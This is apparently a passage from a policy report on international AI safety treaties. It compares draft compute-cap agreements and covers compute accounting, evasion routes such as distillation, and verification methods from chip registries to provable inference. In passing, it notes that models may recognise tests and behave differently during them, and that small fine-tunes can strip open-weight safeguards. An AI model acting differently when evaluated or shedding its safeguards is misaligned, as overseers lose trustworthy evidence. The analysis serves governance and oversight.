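Reporting is the least demanding obligation for states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) gives a political reason to start there, since people may support strict measures only after they have seen concrete harm. The reporting clause would need a broad definition of "serious incident", because a treaty that copied California's narrow one would let a government leave a stolen model unreported until somebody used it.

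An agreement that requires states to evaluate AI models would also have to guarantee evaluators access, because access determines what they can test. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer does. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can also examine the weights and retrain the model, for instance to see what it does without its safeguards. AI safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, so a treaty would also have to oblige parties to accept one another's results. Britain's institute has said, however, that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

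Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to make a safety case, a documented argument that identifies a system's hazards, explains how each could lead to harm, and shows that the remaining risk is below the regulator's maximum. American nuclear regulators have set a goal of this kind for reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. Early safety cases would probably argue that a model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, an argument that gets weaker as models improve. A template on cyberattacks that Britain's institute helped to write takes this approach.

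Belfield expects compute-based regulation to be a light burden, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But developers also release many new versions of their models, so a regulator would have to decide which need a new safety case.

A pause clause has to name the danger, the body that decides whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger the pause, and the activities that must stop. If it stopped only sales, a developer could keep training the model and using it internally. A compute cap avoids judging each model's danger because it applies to every training run above a certain size, including harmless ones. A prohibition on superintelligence addresses the danger directly but, like the Sanders and Casar bill, needs a clear threshold.

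### Three draft treaties

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil set out an early draft treaty modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It would forbid developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however much compute they use. Miotti supports a treaty because he thinks companies can't stop racing by themselves, a reason he also gives in his later call for a ban.

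The 2023 draft is now mainly of historical interest because many existing models exceed its cap. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of them by mid-2025 (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The draft bans possession and use as well as training, so governments that adopted it today would have to withdraw models that their citizens use every day, and they couldn't recall the open-weight ones.

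Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft leaves existing models in use, but nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP or give an existing one more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Runs of up to 10²² FLOP need no permission. For any larger run, the government must first give an international technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. The run can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

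MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. To avoid this problem, the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector needs to prove only that the training run was too large.

The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares the present course to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The draft also restricts research, including work on better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. AI improves through both computing power and algorithms, so the authors think limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

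The research ban is the hardest part of the MIRI draft to defend. The draft cites an American law that since 1946 has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen comes up with it. But it isn't clear that this is constitutional. The government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine, The Progressive, before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on AI research would also affect many more people, most of whom don't intend to build anything dangerous. The draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the agreement would forgo useful capabilities, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but it considers the alternative worse.

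Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder "conditional" treaty. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to accept repeated tests during development. Accredited private auditors would check their security, risk management and "safety culture", a nuclear-industry term for whether staff really put safety first. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues regard compute as a good first filter but an imperfect measure of risk, so they combine several kinds of evidence.

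| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Compute-cap treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compute threshold that safety institutes would set | 10²¹ FLOP for safeguards; 10²⁴ for the ban | 10²² FLOP for approval; 10²³ (existing models) and 10²⁴ (new ones) for the ban |
| Main duty | Audit, and pause if the risk is unacceptable | Ban larger systems, and regulate those in between | Ban larger runs, supervise medium ones and restrict research |
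| Military systems | Ideally covered | Covered | Covered, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Exemptions | None for an international research institute | None for existing models | The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology |

A government that doubts superintelligence is near could still sign the conditional treaty, since it wouldn't require anyone to stop work until somebody finds a danger. But its most important duty depends on the meaning of "unacceptable", which the institutes would have to interpret, probably under pressure from their own governments. MIRI's draft leaves much less to interpretation, but states would bear its full burden from the first day, whether or not the danger is real.

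### Counting training compute

Each of these drafts relies on training compute because a developer can estimate it before a training run begins. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a model performs about two operations per parameter (or weight) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are counted.

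Training a model with 10¹² active parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is slightly above California's threshold, 12 times the EU's threshold and 120 times MIRI's cap. Training a model with 10¹⁰ parameters on 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens would take 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under MIRI's cap.

Proposals differ on where to set the compute threshold for regulation. Scholefield and colleagues found suggestions of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Still, arms control treaties have often used numerical limits, because they leave less room for argument than words like "dangerous". In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

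A threshold set in FLOP needs a careful definition of which operations count. The 2023 draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, so a developer that trained with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers might claim that its operations didn't count. MIRI's draft closes this gap by converting everything to a 16-bit equivalent or counting every operation, whichever gives the higher total.

### How a fixed limit loosens

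Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, the same capability would need 3³ = 27 times less compute after three years.

| Years after signing | Compute needed to match the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model | Cap that would be as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP was at signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
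| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²² |

If the cap stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could legally match the larger model after about four and a half years, or after only three with the fivefold yearly improvement that Ball's estimate implies. A compute cap alone therefore doesn't stop AI from improving, as Finke (2026) also points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. A yearly review, as in the 2023 draft, could miss a jump like that for months.

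Parties could keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve, but it would eventually become too low to enforce. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the cap would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much training in a week. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the facilities needed for training shrink. The best argument for MIRI's research restrictions is that slower progress in algorithms would let the cap stay at a level that inspectors can police.

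A fixed threshold causes a different problem when it triggers a lighter duty, such as reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three years. A threshold that applied only to the largest runs at signing would later apply to many routine ones, and it would miss smaller models that had become as capable as those it first covered.

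### Compute that training totals miss

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or give a model more compute when it answers. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training partly addresses the first three.

Distillation is harder to cover. Suppose a developer trains a new model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a much stronger model. The run takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, far below a cap of 10²⁴, although the new model may inherit abilities that originally took thousands of times as much compute. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the run because it exceeds 10²² FLOP, and they could reject the technique. A treaty with only a cap would allow the run. Negotiators could add the stronger model's compute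 to the total, but the internet contains so much AI-written text that nearly every new model might then exceed the limit. They would have to count only deliberate distillation, which would require investigating where a developer's data came from.

A treaty would also need a separate rule on publishing model weights, because no realistic compute limit would stop people from removing the safeguards of open-weight models. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which could be enough to remove them, takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval. The 2023 draft's ban on "transfer" would presumably work as such a rule for models above its cap.

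Using a model also takes compute, about two operations per active parameter for each token it produces. If the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, it uses 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about one 600-millionth of its training compute, so a user can get a lot of extra reasoning with comparatively little compute. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the compute thresholds in existing regulation counts the compute used to run a model.

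*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests scoring a model by adding the logarithms of its training and usage compute, with a weight for each. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that used 10¹⁸ per answer would score the same as one trained with 10²⁶ that used 10¹⁶. The paper calls this measure imperfect, and states would have to agree on the weights. Counting a model's total use wouldn't work either, because it depends more on how many customers the model has than on how dangerous it is. It would probably be more practical to require evaluators to test each model with as much reasoning time as a well-funded attacker could buy.

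### Capability thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold imposes a duty once a model can do something specific, such as give a novice real help in making a pathogen. A red line marks something that no developer may build or allow, such as a system that copies itself onto other people's computers. The American and Chinese promise to keep decisions about nuclear weapons away from AI is a red line about use. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. A year later, the Call for Control still left its thresholds undefined.

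Limits on capabilities track the danger more closely than limits on compute do. They don't loosen as algorithms improve, and they apply equally to a distilled model and to one that took months to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities for this reason, and settled for limiting compute only because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

Measuring a capability after training is also difficult. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that passing a test for a dangerous ability doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, although a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than helping somebody carry out the work. He suggests tests that would persuade a sceptic, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts do better with the model.

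Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at a rise of ten percentage points in the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task comparable to a dangerous one. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it. The measured increase is 15 points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 25. The trial gives good evidence that the model helps, but it remains unclear whether the model has crossed the threshold. A larger trial would narrow the range but take longer, and the developer would either wait for the result or carry on without it.

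The treaty therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof when a model's safety is in doubt. Righetti assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil argue that developers should have to show that it is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Miotti and Wasil concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so a strict version of their rule would block every frontier model. Safety is even harder to show when models can recognise tests, because they may behave differently during them.

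Any agreement short of a ban would probably work best with both kinds of threshold. Compute would determine which models regulators examine, and the results would determine whether a developer may continue. The conditional treaty works this way. Regulators would also need the power to examine a small model that seemed unusually capable, or developers could still easily use distillation to get around the compute threshold.

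### Military systems, internal use and research

A military exemption would be easy to abuse. If a treaty capped only civilian training, a government could move a large run to its defence ministry and use the same chips. But a treaty that also covered military training would require the United States and China to let foreigners check some of their most secret data centres, and they might refuse to sign. MIRI's draft tries to solve this by relying more on automated checks at sensitive sites and giving foreign inspectors less physical access, though it acknowledges that other countries may find this unfair. Negotiators could also apply the training limits to every model, whoever owns it, while leaving armed forces free to decide how they use AI.

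Whether a treaty covers internal use depends on when its duties begin. If they begin at release, they come too late for accidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face. In the conditional treaty and the MIRI draft, they begin during or before training, so a developer can't avoid them by keeping a model to itself. But MIRI's draft says little about what a company does with a finished model. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by themselves. It warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control their use too, with more intrusive measures. The frontier employees have since warned about automated AI research, so a treaty negotiated now should probably cover internal use from the start, for example by turning the Paris Call's promise about shutting models down into a legal duty.

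Some proposals would let a single international laboratory exceed the limits that apply to everyone else. In a draft by Tolga Bilge, which Scholefield and colleagues review, only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Such a laboratory could study how to control advanced models while free of commercial pressure, and might attract scientists whom the treaty's institutions need. But international ownership doesn't make a model less likely to escape, and whoever ran the laboratory would control the most capable AI in the world. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose such an exemption.

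Exemptions based on a model's purpose have a similar weakness. MIRI's technical body could permit runs above the cap for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. A narrow model that reads scans is no threat, but a very large model trained on all of biology might also be able to help design a pathogen. The exemption would be safer if it depended on what the model could do outside its intended field.

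### Compensation for cross-border harm

The three drafts focus on preventing harm and don't set out how victims would get compensation. Suppose someone uses a Californian company's model to shut down hospitals in Kenya. A hospital that sued would have to establish which country's law applied, whether the developer or a company that adapted the model was at fault, and how the model had caused the damage, probably without access to the evidence. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) expects such harms to become more frequent because developers, adapters and users are often in different countries.

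A treaty could require each party to make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the damage their models cause even if nobody proves they were careless. Tran describes how the United States did this for nuclear reactors in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators had to buy private insurance for roughly the first $60 million of damage, and the federal government guaranteed compensation above that. In a similar scheme for AI, a developer's insurance might pay the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss, a fund that all large developers paid into might cover the next $4 billion, and governments the remaining $5 billion.

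The government layer is the most controversial. Public money also supported compensation for people harmed by Covid vaccines, including in countries with weak courts, but vaccination protects everyone, whereas Tran notes that AI developers mostly pursue commercial interests. State cover could therefore leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits. It would also give developers less reason to be careful, though states could reduce that problem by charging them for the cover, with higher rates for those with poor safety records. The liability rule would also conflict with Ball's plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits over what their customers do. And no fund could make up for a catastrophe on the scale that worries Miotti or MIRI, so liability can only supplement the duties to prevent one.

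States could accept liability themselves, as they did for space objects in a 1972 convention. The Soviet Union eventually paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. A similar rule for AI would give each government a financial reason to supervise its developers, and would let Kenya claim from the United States without suing a company in California. But most frontier developers are American, so the United States would face most of the claims and have the strongest reason to keep such a clause out of the agreement.

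## How compliance could be verified

A government that restrains its own developers under a treaty will want to know that other governments are doing the same. Inspectors would have to determine whether declared data centres are being used only as their owners said, whether a country has large data centres it hasn't declared, and whether a forbidden project could escape notice by using few chips or spreading them across many places.

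In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a forbidden training run in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance in an undeclared one. A government that meant to cheat would use the undeclared one, so its chance of being caught would be 20%.

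### One training run, from the chip factory to a dispute

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in advance, and an American developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on Nvidia H100 chips.

The factory gives every chip an identity number, and a registry records who owns the chip and where it is. Inspectors would need to check only a sample. If 1% of a data centre's chips were missing and inspectors asked to see 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Governments could practise this now on exported chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video inspections of data centres and audits of how much computing power cloud companies give each customer, partly as a trial for later AI agreements.

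The developer next declares how many chips the run needs. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second if the run uses roughly 40% of its capacity, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ over 100 days, so the run needs about 29,000 chips. The developer also gives the code, training data and model weights to a secure system that can check them without showing them to anyone. If the data centre holds 40,000 chips, its owner must also account for the other 11,000, which could do nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations in the same 100 days, enough for a second run above the threshold.

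During the run, meters record how much power the chips draw, and other devices log a sample of the data passing between the chips. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training on their own computer and check whether the results are nearly the same. Repeating just 1% of this run would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 290 H100s working for 100 days, so the inspectors would need a small data centre.

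Inspectors also visit in person, accompanied by American officials. They compare chips with the registry, check the seals and cameras, and interview staff.

Suppose the meters show 8% more electricity than the declared work should have needed. The developer may have restarted the run after a fault, written inefficient code or trained something it didn't declare. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: inspectors ask for an explanation, investigate the discrepancy, demand closer monitoring, and finally ask for a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. A treaty should set a deadline for each step, because a 100-day run could finish while the two governments were still discussing the discrepancy. The inspectors' job would end with a finding, as it does at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports apparent violations and leaves the response to states.

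### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

| Layer | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, code and data a chip used | Early versions exist, but probably aren't secure enough against a state |
| Devices that log data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
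| Power meters and similar sensors, plus repeated samples of training | Whether the declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' activity | Methods are incomplete, and someone must build the sensors and secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about and are willing to report | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between what people say and what their employer declared | Could start with little preparation |
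| National intelligence agencies | Undeclared data centres, and false declarations | Already at work |

The main reason to combine the layers is that they have different weaknesses. Features inside a chip would give the most detail, but they are reliable only if the chip is secure. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's features of this kind. If existing chips were unsuitable, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate sensors can be fitted to chips already in use, and the two governments could design and inspect them together. But the sensors infer what a chip is doing from the outside, so their results have a margin of error.

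People who work on AI models can report violations that sensors in a declared data centre would miss, such as an undeclared data centre or an attempt to tamper with the sensors. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Nobody knows how many of these people would report a violation, though, and a state can limit a secret project to a few trusted staff. As AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will be able to notice violations.

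Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. That is optimistic for the three layers that depend on people, since they call the reliability of those layers unclear. They seem right that those three layers could provide some assurance soon, while a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress.

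Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion by examining three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. To locate chips, inspectors could start counting them and installing cameras immediately. Chips could eventually report their own locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but they would need better protection against tampering.

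For the second task, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links between its chips but only a slow link to everything else. It could still answer users' questions, which requires little data to be sent in or out, but it couldn't usefully join a large training run. They think one type of tamper-resistant monitoring device could be ready to fit to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

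They are frank about the weaknesses. Most of the mechanisms need years of research, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that matter. Rerunning samples of the training requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". If training is spread over many sites, inspectors may have to monitor fairly small ones. Even if inspectors are certain they have the right model, current evaluations may not reveal whether it is dangerous. The two papers agree on most of this, but they aren't fully independent, since each group drew on the other's work or comments.

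#### Tests in 2026

The most concrete new result is FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic and its partners released in November 2026 for verifying models in use rather than in training. It produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

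An evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. Making a proof takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as running the model normally, but a company wouldn't have to prove every reply. At the lower figure, proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to its computing. A harder problem is that the test used a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and most commercial services don't run models that way. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched that version's top choice at every token. FlashProve also doesn't verify anything about how a developer trained the model.

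Other work deals with whole data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Two start-ups, Lucid Computing and Amodo Design, are building tools to show whether chips are running an approved model or training a new one, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). None of these tools can find an undeclared data centre.

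David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. He describes himself as a non-expert, but his conclusion is consistent with both technical papers. Better verification tools would make a pause much cheaper by letting data centres continue permitted work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up development of these tools now, even though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

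### Why lower limits are much harder to verify

The number of chips inspectors have to find depends directly on the limit. The table assumes a 100-day run at 40% of capacity. It allows 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the servers and cooling, and about 2 kilowatts for each B200, a newer Nvidia chip that does roughly 2.25 times as much work.

| Size of run | H100s needed | Power | B200s needed | Power |
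|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | 13,000 | 26 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 1,300 | 2.6 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 130 | 0.26 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, because sites of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. In the one test they cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. Still, a 10-megawatt data centre full of H100s could do about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Satellites should therefore find a site large enough for the 10²⁶ run in the table, but they might well miss one that could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

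Smaller data centres are also far more common. A 2023 estimate put the worldwide number at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts within a few years, but not every site above 0.1 megawatts, which would include sites at universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

Inspectors can avoid this problem by tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten, and Scher and Thiergart, consider this more dependable, and it works for small numbers of chips as well as large ones. Tracking chips that companies have already sold is much harder. Of 20.2 million AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

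Those million chips are surely scattered among many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide. But if they were all H100s, they would be about 34 times the number needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run and over 3,000 times the number needed for a 10²⁴ run. A registry missing that many chips could support a duty to declare the largest runs, but not a strict cap at 10²⁴. MIRI's draft treaty would have inspectors monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, which need only a handful of chips. Inspectors could not realistically check for runs that small from outside, so they would depend on the registry and on whistleblowers.

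Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it. Verifying even the higher limits would therefore require whistleblowers and intelligence agencies as well as satellites.

### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can count

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missile but could keep the SS-25, although the two had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts how American inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings, and argues that a model's weights and code give no comparable sign of how it will behave. That is true of behaviour, but training uses physical resources such as chips, buildings and electricity, so a limit on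 training is closer to traditional arms control than a limit on what a model may do.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons inspections | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable | Uranium and plutonium, by weight | Declared weapons and listed chemicals, by weight | Chips, power and training compute |
| Secret | Weapon designs and enrichment methods | Commercial formulas and processes | Weights, code, data and military uses |
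| Access to a suspect site | 24 hours' notice in states that accept the stronger rules, and sometimes two | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | No rule exists |

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. That amount doesn't fall each year, unlike the compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability. Chemical weapons inspectors also had a clear total to check, the 72,000 tonnes that states had declared, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of all of it.

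Undeclared activity has been much harder to deal with. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it. Iran wasn't applying it in early 2012, when the agency asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex. Inspectors didn't get in until September 2015. The chemical weapons treaty lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no party demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

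A delay of 108 hours would matter little to AI inspectors counting chips, because 29,000 of them take a long time to move, but it would matter a great deal if they were trying to find out who had a copy of a finished model. An AI treaty would do better to rely on cameras and meters that run all the time than on the right to demand a visit. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would also need a way to receive and check their tips.

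### Monitoring and secrecy

Governments and companies can reasonably object that inspectors might steal secrets. A developer's weights and training methods are worth billions of dollars, and some data centres are used for military work. Nuclear negotiators faced the same problem in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a test ban and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides left underground tests out of that year's treaty. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI worsens this conflict between verification and secrecy, because better analysis helps inspectors detect violations but also lets them infer more secrets from the same data.

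Computers could run the checks so that inspectors need not see secret information. With "confidential computing", a secure part of a chip runs a test that both sides have approved and releases only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run safety evaluations without exposing the model or the test. Baker and colleagues also describe a secure data centre where the inspecting side supplies the computers and the inspected side controls everything that leaves the building. The centre could take in a great deal of information and release perhaps only a "pass" or "fail". This protects secrets well if the equipment is secure, but current chips may not be secure enough to resist an attack by a state.

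The chemical weapons treaty offers legal precedents too. It lets a state cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. The state can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The American law that carries out the treaty requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry, and lets companies seek compensation if an inspection exposes their trade secrets. An AI treaty could copy all these provisions. Military sites would remain the hardest case, though a government might accept a sealed power meter in a building that no foreigner could enter.

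Some critics worry more about surveillance than about secrets. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections. The essay compares these requirements to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. The comparison works for limits that affect a few hundred large data centres, but it is weaker for lower limits, which would require inspectors to have access to universities and small companies.

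Plan A would also eventually let either government halt the chips remotely. A verification system that can shut down chips is far more threatening than one that only monitors them, and Free Times reports that China rebuked Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers proposed tracking and remotely disabling chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any remote shutdown. An agreement would probably be easier to negotiate if it kept monitoring and shutdown separate.

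### How much certainty each obligation needs

In 1963, whether three inspections or seven were enough depended on how much doubt each government would accept, so no technical expert could have settled the question. For AI, the acceptable level of doubt should depend on how much harm one undetected violation could do and whether inspectors would get another chance to catch it. The percentages below are rough judgements, not results from a study.

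| Obligation | What inspectors need to establish | Confidence that would suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Developers aren't hiding incidents | About 30% for each hidden incident |
| Evaluate independently | The model released is the one that evaluators tested | About 90% |
| License | No large run starts without approval | About 80%, before the run ends |
| Pause | The named model's training and use have stopped | About 95%, within days |
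| Cap compute | No run exceeds the cap anywhere | About 90%, before the run ends |
| Prohibit superintelligence | Nobody is building it anywhere | As close to certainty as possible |

A low detection rate is enough for incident reports because violations would tend to repeat. If inspectors catch 30% of hidden incidents, a developer that hides ten has a 97% chance of being caught at least once. A pause needs more certainty but is easier to check, because switched-off chips draw almost no power. A licensing rule needs less certainty than a cap, since many unlicensed runs would be harmless.

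Penalties can make up for some uncertainty in detection. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gained 1 point by cheating. A penalty of 2 points would deter it if the chance of detection were above 50%, and a penalty of 4 points if the chance were above 25%. This reasoning fails for a prohibition on superintelligence if, as its supporters believe, a single violation could be fatal, because there might be nobody left to impose the penalty.

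Combining layers of verification also helps. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, three layers would detect it about 88% of the time, and six about 98%. Real layers aren't fully independent, because a state that can silence its engineers can probably also mislead interviewers. Governments could verify incident reports and independent evaluations fairly well with people and methods they already have, and could probably verify a duty to declare runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. They couldn't yet verify a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with confidence close to 90%.

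## Which states must join, and what would make them comply

Inspectors can check only the states that let them in, so a treaty needs the right members and must give them reasons to stay.

### The states an agreement could not do without

The United States and China matter most. Their companies build nearly all frontier models, and about 82% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 is in those two countries. If either stayed out, its developers could keep training models that other countries had agreed not to train.

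The other 18% of computing power is very roughly 3.5 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, enough for about 120 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could rent some of it to escape limits at home. The American government already worries about this, though for reasons of competition. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States. A treaty that limited training would need such countries either to join or to accept inspectors.

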